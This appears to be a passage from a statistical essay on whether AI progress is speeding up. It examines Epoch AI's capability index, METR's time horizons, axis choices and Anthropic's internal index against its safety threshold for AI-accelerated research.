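It judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. Starting from an early cut-off (June 2024 for the ECI), it fitted each curve to the data so far, measured the error on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. This is a better test than how closely a curve follows the points used to fit it, because a flexible curve can fit the noise in those points and then predict badly.

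Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because the timing of releases can make progress seem to speed up or slow down. One version used only record scores, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a line between records, so that a burst of releases no longer counted as extra evidence. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions.

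On three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), a single straight line predicted less well than the accelerating curves. The pair of separate lines predicted best across the three, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The shape is also uncertain. It could be a jump, a sudden change in slope or a smooth upward curve, and relabeling the scale affects these differently.

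Epoch AI first took the logarithm of the time horizon to put progress on an "approximately linear scale". On that scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time, so "acceleration" means the doublings come faster. If Epoch AI had used minutes instead, a constant doubling time would itself have counted as acceleration.

In Epoch AI's earlier data, the choice of axis changes how much progress appears to have sped up. GPT-4's time horizon was 5.4 minutes, o1's was 39 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289. Measured in minutes, growth was about 14 times as fast between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 as between GPT-4 and o1. Measured in doublings, it was 1.9 times as fast. The logarithm is the cautious choice here because it makes acceleration harder to find than minutes would. But an axis that compressed long horizons further could make even the 1.9-fold acceleration disappear. Cross-validation wouldn't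 settle which axis to use, because it only compares curves on the same axis. Its prediction errors are also in units of that axis, so a 3-point miss counts the same at ECI 160 as at 130.

All of this also applies to the ECI. Epoch AI did not transform it because the logistic formula already puts it on a scale where equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal factors. But keeping that scale was a choice of units, just as taking the logarithm was.

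In September 2026 Epoch AI published a simpler version with newer data. It fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models, and reported gains of 14 points a year for the first group and 6 for the second. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The trend values it published give slopes of 14.2 and 6.4, a ratio of 2.2 and a break-even stretch of about 0.45.

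The non-reasoning records run from 126.2 to 137.6 and the reasoning records from 136.6 to 162.5, so the two lines overlap by only about one point. The 2.2 therefore depends on a point in the 150s representing the same gain in capability as a point in the 130s.

The evidence for the jump is stronger. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on 12 September 2024, and the first non-reasoning model in the table to beat it was GPT-4.5, on 27 February 2025. By this measure, reasoning models were 168 days ahead of non-reasoning models, a lag that doesn't depend on how the scores are spaced.

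### Stitching old tests to new ones

Another objection is that, even if the index did rise faster in 2024, the cause may be the tests rather than the models. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Epoch AI says the index compares models over a longer period by "stitching together benchmarks". Where one benchmark replaces another, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

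A capability index could show progress speeding up even if real capability grew at a constant rate. Suppose real capability rises by 10 units every year. On an old benchmark, a 10-unit rise multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7. A new benchmark separates models more sharply, so the same rise multiplies the odds by about 7.4, the square of that factor. If an analyst assumes that both benchmarks are equally steep and counts every factor of 2.7 as 10 index points, the index rises by 10 points in the first year, measured on the old benchmark, and by 20 in the second, measured on the new one.

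The ECI improves on this analyst's method by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark, which psychometricians call its discrimination. If enough models have middling scores on both the old and new benchmarks, their results show that the new one is steeper, and the fit corrects for it. The objection therefore holds only if the correction is incomplete or the new benchmarks differ from the old in kind, not just in steepness.

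Lewis argues mainly that the 2024 speed-up reflects a change in the kind of ability being measured. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where one would expect those models to do well. The ECI combines all benchmarks into one dimension, called "general capability". If the mix of hard tests shifts towards reasoning, that dimension does too, and models that are strong at reasoning rise above the old trend. Lewis's concern is that people choose tests for the abilities they hope or fear models have gained, not that developers train models to the tests.

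If this happened, it would appear in the statistical model partly as higher capability for the new models and partly as higher discrimination for the new benchmarks. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on do have higher discrimination, about 1.5 times the average of earlier ones, and that discrimination tends to rise with difficulty. The ratio grows to about 2 without the fitting procedure's mild penalty, which pulls the discrimination estimates towards a common value.

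The penalty allows a rough estimate of how much an incomplete correction could matter. If the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as steep, it overstates later gains by a third. A later point would then be worth 0.75 of an earlier one, and the speed-up would shrink from 1.85 to about 1.4. This mechanism alone wouldn't cancel the speed-up, which would require a later point to be worth only 0.54 of an earlier one. Lewis suspects that the penalty is too mild to matter much. The tilt towards reasoning could add to the effect, but nobody has estimated by how much.

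Lewis acknowledges that the discrimination figures prove little. They are consistent with his explanation, but also with the new benchmarks being better at discriminating between models, the index correcting for this properly, and the speed-up being real. A third possibility is that most tested models sit near ECI 150. Much easier or much harder benchmarks would then have few scores, or scores mostly near 0% or 100%, which could lower their estimated discrimination regardless of their true discrimination.

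He also concedes that the exact curve matters less than one might fear. Across models, the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with plain rank, so a chart of ranks alone looks much the same. A reader suggested re-estimating the index with other common curves, or only with benchmarks older than the model they test. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would survive a change of curve and shrink only mildly if only older benchmarks were used. He added that he wouldn't take such a result as confirming the speed-up. But if the speed-up vanished, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't real, so the test seems worth running.

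The 0.97 correlation is a smaller concession than it sounds. In the original analysis, the scores of the 17 records also have a 0.97 correlation with their release dates, and Epoch AI found that the slope of that relationship nearly doubled. A correlation that high means that two quantities rise together, but one can still speed up relative to the other.

### The measure that didn't speed up

Epoch AI's cross-checks are the best available answer to Lewis's essay, though they came out four months before it. If the ECI's bend came from its particular mix of benchmarks, measures with other mixes shouldn't all bend at the same time. Two of the three other measures did bend, but a single straight line best predicted the third, the index built from WeirdML V2.

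Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML tests an unusual skill, because a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on work under such limits. Lewis sees WeirdML as close to a control group. It is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so no switch from old tests to new ones can bend its trend.

Both explanations fit the data, which are too limited to distinguish between them. Only about one year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models, so, as Epoch AI points out, there is little statistical power to detect a break even if there was one.

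The mathematics index is a somewhat better test of Lewis's account, which has to explain why that index did speed up. He notes that MATH Level 5, a set of hard school-competition problems, is the only one of its main components from before 2024, and that its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the later ones. The mathematics index therefore also shifts to more discriminating tests, though the change is smaller than in the ECI. Lewis thinks its speed-up is smaller too, as would be expected if more discriminating tests cause speed-ups, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. Epoch AI fitted this index to individual questions and added results from MathArena, a separate collection of competition problems, so its mix of tests isn't exactly the same as the ECI's.

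METR's time horizon looks like the most independent evidence of the speedup because it measures task length and not an abstract score, but it may share a distortion with the ECI. Lewis finds that the shortest quarter or so of METR's tasks come mostly from a set of brief software actions, and most of the rest come from a set of longer projects timed with human workers. A long project is roughly a chain of short actions that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on one action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of 20 rises from 12% to 36%. Longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply than short ones, and METR's scores do begin to climb faster at about the point where the models finish the short set and move on to the long one. If the two measures do share this distortion, their agreement is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems.

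That argument shows that the agreement could be an artefact, not that it is one. The jump in September 2024 is harder to explain away than the change of slope, because o1-mini and its non-reasoning rivals came out within months of one another and were tested on many of the same benchmarks. The mix of benchmarks could still have favoured the reasoning models, but a mismatch between early and late benchmarks can't explain a gap between models released at about the same time.

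Even a real speed-up on these measures may not be general. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and AI companies have explicitly targeted them. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. In its FAQ, Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would lead the index to overestimate some models. Both problems would remain even if index points were equal units.

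## METR's time horizons: the same progress as a straight line or an exponential

On a linear chart in hours, METR's time horizons stay close to zero until 2024 and then climb steeply. On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis doubles the horizon, the same points lie fairly close to a straight line, much as the best ECI scores do. The same progress can therefore look explosive or steady, depending on the chart. Minutes are equal units of time, but that doesn't necessarily make the linear chart the true one.

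### How METR fits a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. In Lewis's notation, with natural logarithms, the curve is

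$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its probability of success is one half. The slope α shows how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR bases a task's difficulty mostly on measured human completion times, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

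The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two estimates put α at about 0.58. The model should then succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks, with its odds of success falling by a third each time task length doubles.

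The 50% figure was a record, but the 27-minute figure was about level with older models. The ranking differs between the two figures because METR fits a separate curve, with its own slope, to each model. A monotone rescaling could not cause this, because it keeps the models in order. Anyone who uses horizons to rank models therefore has to choose a success rate first.

Minutes form a ratio scale for the length of a task, but the number of minutes depends on who does the task. If METR had hired people who were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve and the ratios between them would stay the same, as with a change of unit. But if the faster people's advantage grew with the length of the task, so that they needed two hours for a four-hour task and four hours for a 16-hour one, a model whose horizon had quadrupled from four hours to 16 would have only doubled it, from two hours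 to four. The trend would still be exponential, but its doubling time would be twice as long.

Calling a model with twice the horizon "twice as capable" requires an assumption beyond the fit. As with the ECI, the predicted scores are the same on either scale, here h or log h.

### One history in two shapes

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons for five well-known models. The same gains look very different in minutes and in doublings:

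| Model | 50% horizon | Minutes gained per month since the previous row | Doublings per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 18 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 90 | 4.0 |

Progress measured in minutes sped up at every step, and the last rate was about 300 times the first. When the same progress is measured in doublings, it slowed down and then sped up, and the last rate was only a third higher than the first.

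The ECI behaves like the last column. At launch, Epoch AI said that about 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the horizon should grow in proportion to 2^(s/5), where s is the best ECI score. If the best score rises by a steady 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase. A straight line rising 15 points a year on Epoch AI's chart would then describe the same progress as an eightfold yearly rise on METR's.

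The exchange rate of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon is rough, and small errors in it compound. A gain of 15 points a year multiplies the horizon by about 13 at 4 points per doubling, but by less than 6 at 6 points per doubling. Lee's horizons give about 5 points per doubling between GPT-4 and o1, but only about 3.5 between o1 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's two fitted speed-ups implied the opposite trend, with later points corresponding to fewer doublings. The horizons are so noisy that it's hard to say more than that 5 was a fair average when Epoch AI proposed it.

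Lewis's third chart shows the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes. This too rises roughly in a straight line, with a bend in 2024. Each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about 6 percentage points. This would follow if METR's tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, because each doubling of length would then contain the same share of the tasks. When a model's horizon doubles, its whole success curve shifts by one doubling, and the model gains that share. A share of 6% implies that the suite spans about 17 doublings, roughly from one second to 30 hours.

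So 15 ECI points, 18 percentage points of raw score and an eightfold increase in the time horizon all describe the same good year of progress, though only the eightfold increase looks explosive.

### A version bump bigger than all earlier progress

In METR's corrected data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Lewis points out that if minutes measure capability, this upgrade, which Anthropic released within three months, was a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

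He thinks this is absurd, and that the usual caveats don't help. If horizons overstate real ability by some factor, or are off by a fixed amount, correcting them is an affine rescaling, so the second gap is still about 1.45 times the first. Only a non-linear change shrinks that ratio. In doublings, the step to Opus 4.6 is 1.3, compared with 9.2 from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5.

Lewis admits the example is a bit unfair. Opus 4.6 was above trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and at 80% success the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But whenever a quantity more than doubles in one step, that step adds more than all the growth before it, so an exponential will keep producing such cases. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the gains up to Opus 4.1, at both success rates.

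The argument's weakness is that it relies on an intuition about the sizes of gaps, which are themselves in dispute. Someone who already believes that recent models dwarf all earlier ones can accept the conclusion. To persuade that person, Lewis needs a reason why measuring in minutes would stretch the scale.

His suggestion is that the exponential comes from people. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with how far its difficulty exceeds the person's ability:

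$$\text{time} \propto 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

An adult can recall a multiplication fact in a second but might need weeks with a textbook to answer a doctoral exam question in mathematics. That is roughly a million times as long, but few people would say a doctoral student is a million times better at mathematics. Psychologists find that completion times on tests are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that differences in ability multiply the time taken. Similarly, METR found that its own engineers completed tasks taken from METR's code about ten times as fast as hired workers did.

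If this is right, each equal step in the difficulty a model can handle multiplies its horizon by the same factor. The logarithm of the horizon is then the natural interval scale, and the steep curve in hours reflects how human working time depends on difficulty. But the relation could be only approximately exponential, and this account has no measure of difficulty independent of the human working times that difficulty is supposed to explain. The argument is therefore a plausible reason to prefer the logarithm, but it does not prove that the logarithm's units are equal.

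The best reply is that task length is what matters for work. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do jobs twice as long might be worth about twice as much, whether or not minutes measure its capability. Lewis takes this argument seriously but doubts that output rises in proportion to horizons. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

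METR points out that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's eight-hour day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and its human workers start them without an employee's background knowledge. Minutes are therefore the right unit for measuring how long a task of this kind a model can do, but a poor one for judging whether progress is speeding up, unless there is a specific reason to think that value grows in proportion to minutes.

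The choice between a straight line and an exponential has a large effect on forecasts. GPT-5 had a time horizon of three hours, and Opus 4.6, six months later, had one of 12 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at that rate, models will reach a working month of about 167 hours less than a year after Opus 4.6. If it instead keeps growing by nine hours every six months, they will take more than eight years. Any forecast that names a horizon at which AI could take over coding has already assumed one of these two trends.

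### What the latest measurements can settle

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or yearly rises of 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold. At 5 ECI points per doubling, Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days, which agrees well with METR's estimate since 2023 but not with its estimate since 2024. METR has since corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293.

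Measurements are less reliable at the long end of the scale. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had already called the suite nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to estimate how long these take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 18 ECI points at the launch exchange rate, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

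METR's original paper compared an exponential with a straight line in minutes and with a hyperbola, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. The rejection of a straight line in minutes looks safe, because time horizons rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours in four years and most of that gain came in the last six months. But the comparison ends before the models that matter for judging whether the doublings are getting faster. Epoch AI later compared eight curves and found that the data favoured some acceleration in the doublings, but it couldn't determine which kind.

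The newest points do little to show which doubling time is right. Extrapolating six months from GPT-5's three hours predicts a time horizon for Opus 4.6 of 5.7 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 7.9 hours with 131 days, and 12.4 hours with 89 days. All three predictions fall inside METR's interval for the model. Lee concluded in April that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact, and this calculation supports him.

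The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating each task's human time as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. If the factor of 2.3 applies to all models alike, it is equivalent to a change of unit, and it moves the date of any given horizon by about 1.2 doubling times, or three and a half months at the fastest of METR's rates.

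ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger workers, a bias that can't be tested with the published data. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker. The distortion would grow with task length, so it would change the doubling time itself.

METR's next update, published on 20 November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement.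 METR staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An appendix to the update describes a modelling method for an index called the MCI. An index can include results for tasks with no measured human time, which is useful once long tasks become hard to time. Unlike a time in minutes, though, an index score has no unit. If METR builds the MCI by fitting a curve, as Epoch AI does with the ECI, the steps that count as equal will depend on that curve in the same way.

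Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed to a related mismatch in the spring. Mythos looked dramatic on METR's chart but wasn't far off trend on the ECI. The choice of axis explains some of this mismatch. METR put Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more, against 12 for Opus 4.6. The four-hour rise from 12 hours to 16 is nearly seven times the 36 minutes gained from GPT-4 to o1, but it is only 0.4 of a doubling, or about 2 ECI points. Marcus also objected that 50% success is a low bar, which no choice of axis addresses.

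### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

All of METR's numbers come from tasks built for testing. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that such tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a computer scores every task, there are no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and resources are seldom tight.

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, published by the writer Ramez Naam in November 2026, estimates the size of the difference. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published success rates, by task length, for AI agents on their staff's own work. From these, Naam works out that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons at 80%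 success are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Unequal index points can't explain a gap that large. For a model 15 points above GPT-5, changing the exchange rate from 5 points per doubling to 6 lowers the predicted horizon by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the gap must come from the tasks and from whose completion times are used. METR says its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its workers lack context, and Naam reports estimates that this alone could account for a factor of ten. He also acknowledges that AI 2027 expected a gap.

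A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because it amounts to five doublings, which would delay the curve by 15 to 22 months at METR's two faster rates without changing its shape. Naam concedes this. His stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

The published success rates allow a rough check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If we place each group at its geometric middle and run METR's logistic curve through the two points, we get these horizons:

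| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

At 80% success, Naam is right that progress was slow. At 50%, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, slower than METR's recent trend but not drastically. The curve became flatter because agents improved a lot on long tasks, where they usually failed, and little on short ones. Two points are limited evidence, though, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, so the second row is much less reliable than the first.

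The index gives a faster pace than either row. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 5 points per doubling, that is one doubling every 3.7 months. The article also reports OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as models improved. If researchers now give agents harder two-hour jobs and vaguer ten-minute ones, the measured horizons understate progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like work.

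## Anthropic's safety threshold and METR's estimate of a doubled pace

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks and includes unreleased Anthropic models. In 2026 its slope became evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI development enough to cross one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and in November it estimated that the AECI was rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

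### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to capability levels, one of which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". METR describes the danger that AI that greatly speeds up AI development could very suddenly lead to extreme and risky capabilities.

In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration through effective training compute. This measure combines the computing power used to train a model with the savings from better methods, so a method that needs half the computing power for the same result doubles effective compute. The threshold was two years of average growth within one year, based on the average from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The current test is a sustained doubling of the pace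 of AI progress attributable to AI.

The older definition measures progress in multiples of computing power, which form a ratio scale, and counts a 35-fold rise as one year of progress wherever it starts. This unit is a choice, as is taking the logarithm of a time horizon, but Anthropic wrote it down, so two people with the same figures would agree on the answer. "Doubling the pace of progress" does not specify what to count.

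The newer wording also allows two quite different comparisons. One is with history: did Anthropic gain twice as much this year as in an average earlier year? The answer depends on how the index spaces its points. The other comparison is with a world in which Anthropic's researchers had no AI to help them:

$$M = \frac{\text{time the advance would have taken without AI}}{\text{time it took with AI}}$$

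Because both times are for the same advance, M is the same on every scale that keeps the order. Nobody can observe the time in the numerator, so Anthropic and METR have measured the first comparison, using the AECI, and then argued separately about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

### The slope in Anthropic's system cards

Benchmark scores are much easier to get than estimates of effective compute, since Anthropic tests each new model anyway. In April 2026 it published AECI trend lines in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on capabilities and risks that accompanies the model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's two versions of the trend. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio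 of 4.28.

The ratio of 4.28 rests on very little time. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the steeper line covers 61 days. Over so short a period, an error of one point in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart, Forecasting AI Futures put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. That works out at 48 points a year, already well short of 67.4. (A fitted line needn't pass through either model, which may be part of the difference.)

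The article's title comes from the higher figure, since 4.28 times the normal pace for two months is about 8.6 months of progress. If time horizons double every three months, that much progress would have raised Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 87 hours. The 8-point gain, at 5 points per doubling, would have raised it to about 36 hours. METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, so we can't tell from its measurement which estimate is closer.

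Anthropic cautioned that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. Nine days after Mythos Preview, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Forecasting AI Futures concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

A one-off jump can raise a slope ratio considerably. At 15.5 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 2.6 points in those 61 days, so the jump added about 5.4 points. Adding this to a year of otherwise unchanged progress makes that year 1.35 times as fast as the one before. Progress would return to its earlier pace the next year, which is presumably why the threshold is for a *sustained* doubling.

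The later cards gave lower ratios than 1.86. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores and AECI values for unreleased models, along with sample tasks. They also saw internal surveys, forecasts for a future model, and records of training compute, efficiency gains, headcount and code output. They interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

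On the AECI, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR judges, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3.

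METR explains that a marked speed-up would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to compensate. Most of the staff on the project came to accept the estimate of a doubling, though disagreement remained within the team.

The assessment expresses the ratio in calendar time. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Although the comparison is stated in dates, it could change if the scores were rescaled, unlike a measurement of time. It equates a gain at the top of the scale with a gain lower down, and we can check that only by subtracting scores.

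METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, with training runs that ended in July, August to September, and September to October. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could still be explained by one jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but the unreleased models rule that out. So the evidence that the faster pace has lasted comes largely from three models that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test.

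Because the comparison includes unreleased models, it is also fair only if all models are dated in the same way. Suppose developers usually release a model two months after they finish training it, and an analyst dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training. The "year" since October 2025 would then contain about 14 months of work, and a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 after correcting for this.

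METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against its policy.

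Because of the redactions, outsiders can't refit the AECI with a different curve or without the internal benchmarks. They can still calculate how unequal its points would have to be to change the conclusion.

### How unequal the points would have to be

The variable v is the average worth of a later point when an earlier one is worth 1. For each reported ratio, the speed-up vanishes at one value of v, the break-even stretch, and the ratio is exactly 2 at another.

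| Estimate | Slope ratio | v at which the speed-up vanishes | v at which the ratio is exactly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| METR, lower end of the interval | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| METR, central estimate | 1.9 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
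| METR, upper end of the interval | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

On the central estimate, the speed-up disappears only if later points are worth, on average, about half as much as earlier ones. That is a large departure from equal units, but the drop from one point to the next could be small. Anthropic gained about 24 points between March 2024 and October 2025, at 15 points a year, and about 29 in the following year. If each point is worth about 2.5% less than the one below it, the average speeds in the two periods are equal, and a point at the top of the range is worth a little over a quarter of one at the bottom.

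Whether the ratio reaches 2 is far more sensitive to differences in what a point is worth. An estimate of 1.9 would rise to 2 if later points were worth just 5% more than earlier ones, an increase of about 0.2% from each point to the next. I can't think of a test that would detect so small a drift. Similarly, an estimate of 2.1 would fall to 2 if later points were worth about 5% less.

Time horizons give a rough sense of how much v might vary. If the unit is a doubling of task length, Epoch AI's fitted speed-ups for 2024 put v at about 0.76, while Lee's rounded horizons for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 put it at about 1.4. Multiplying 1.9 by these values gives 1.4 and 2.7. Both estimates are crude, and neither is about Anthropic's models in 2026, so they show only that people who use a doubling of task length as their unit could get a result above or below 2.

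METR's caveats can be read as guesses about v, and again they differ in direction. METR warns that it may overestimate the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. If models have lately improved more on those tasks than on others, a recent point represents less general progress than an old one, and v is below 1. But METR also warns that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, which would put v above 1 for anyone who cares mainly about impact.

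METR also cautions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. This caveat is unrelated to rescaling. If the normal pace was 18 points a year rather than 15, the ratio drops to 1.6.

Even if the units were equal, statistical error would leave the threshold undecided, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Adding more models will narrow that interval but not the range of v. I think Anthropic's benchmark progress very probably sped up, but we can't determine from the AECI whether it doubled.

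### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The cause of the speed-up is a separate dispute, and Anthropic's position on it has shifted. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not substantiate this publicly because the details were sensitive.

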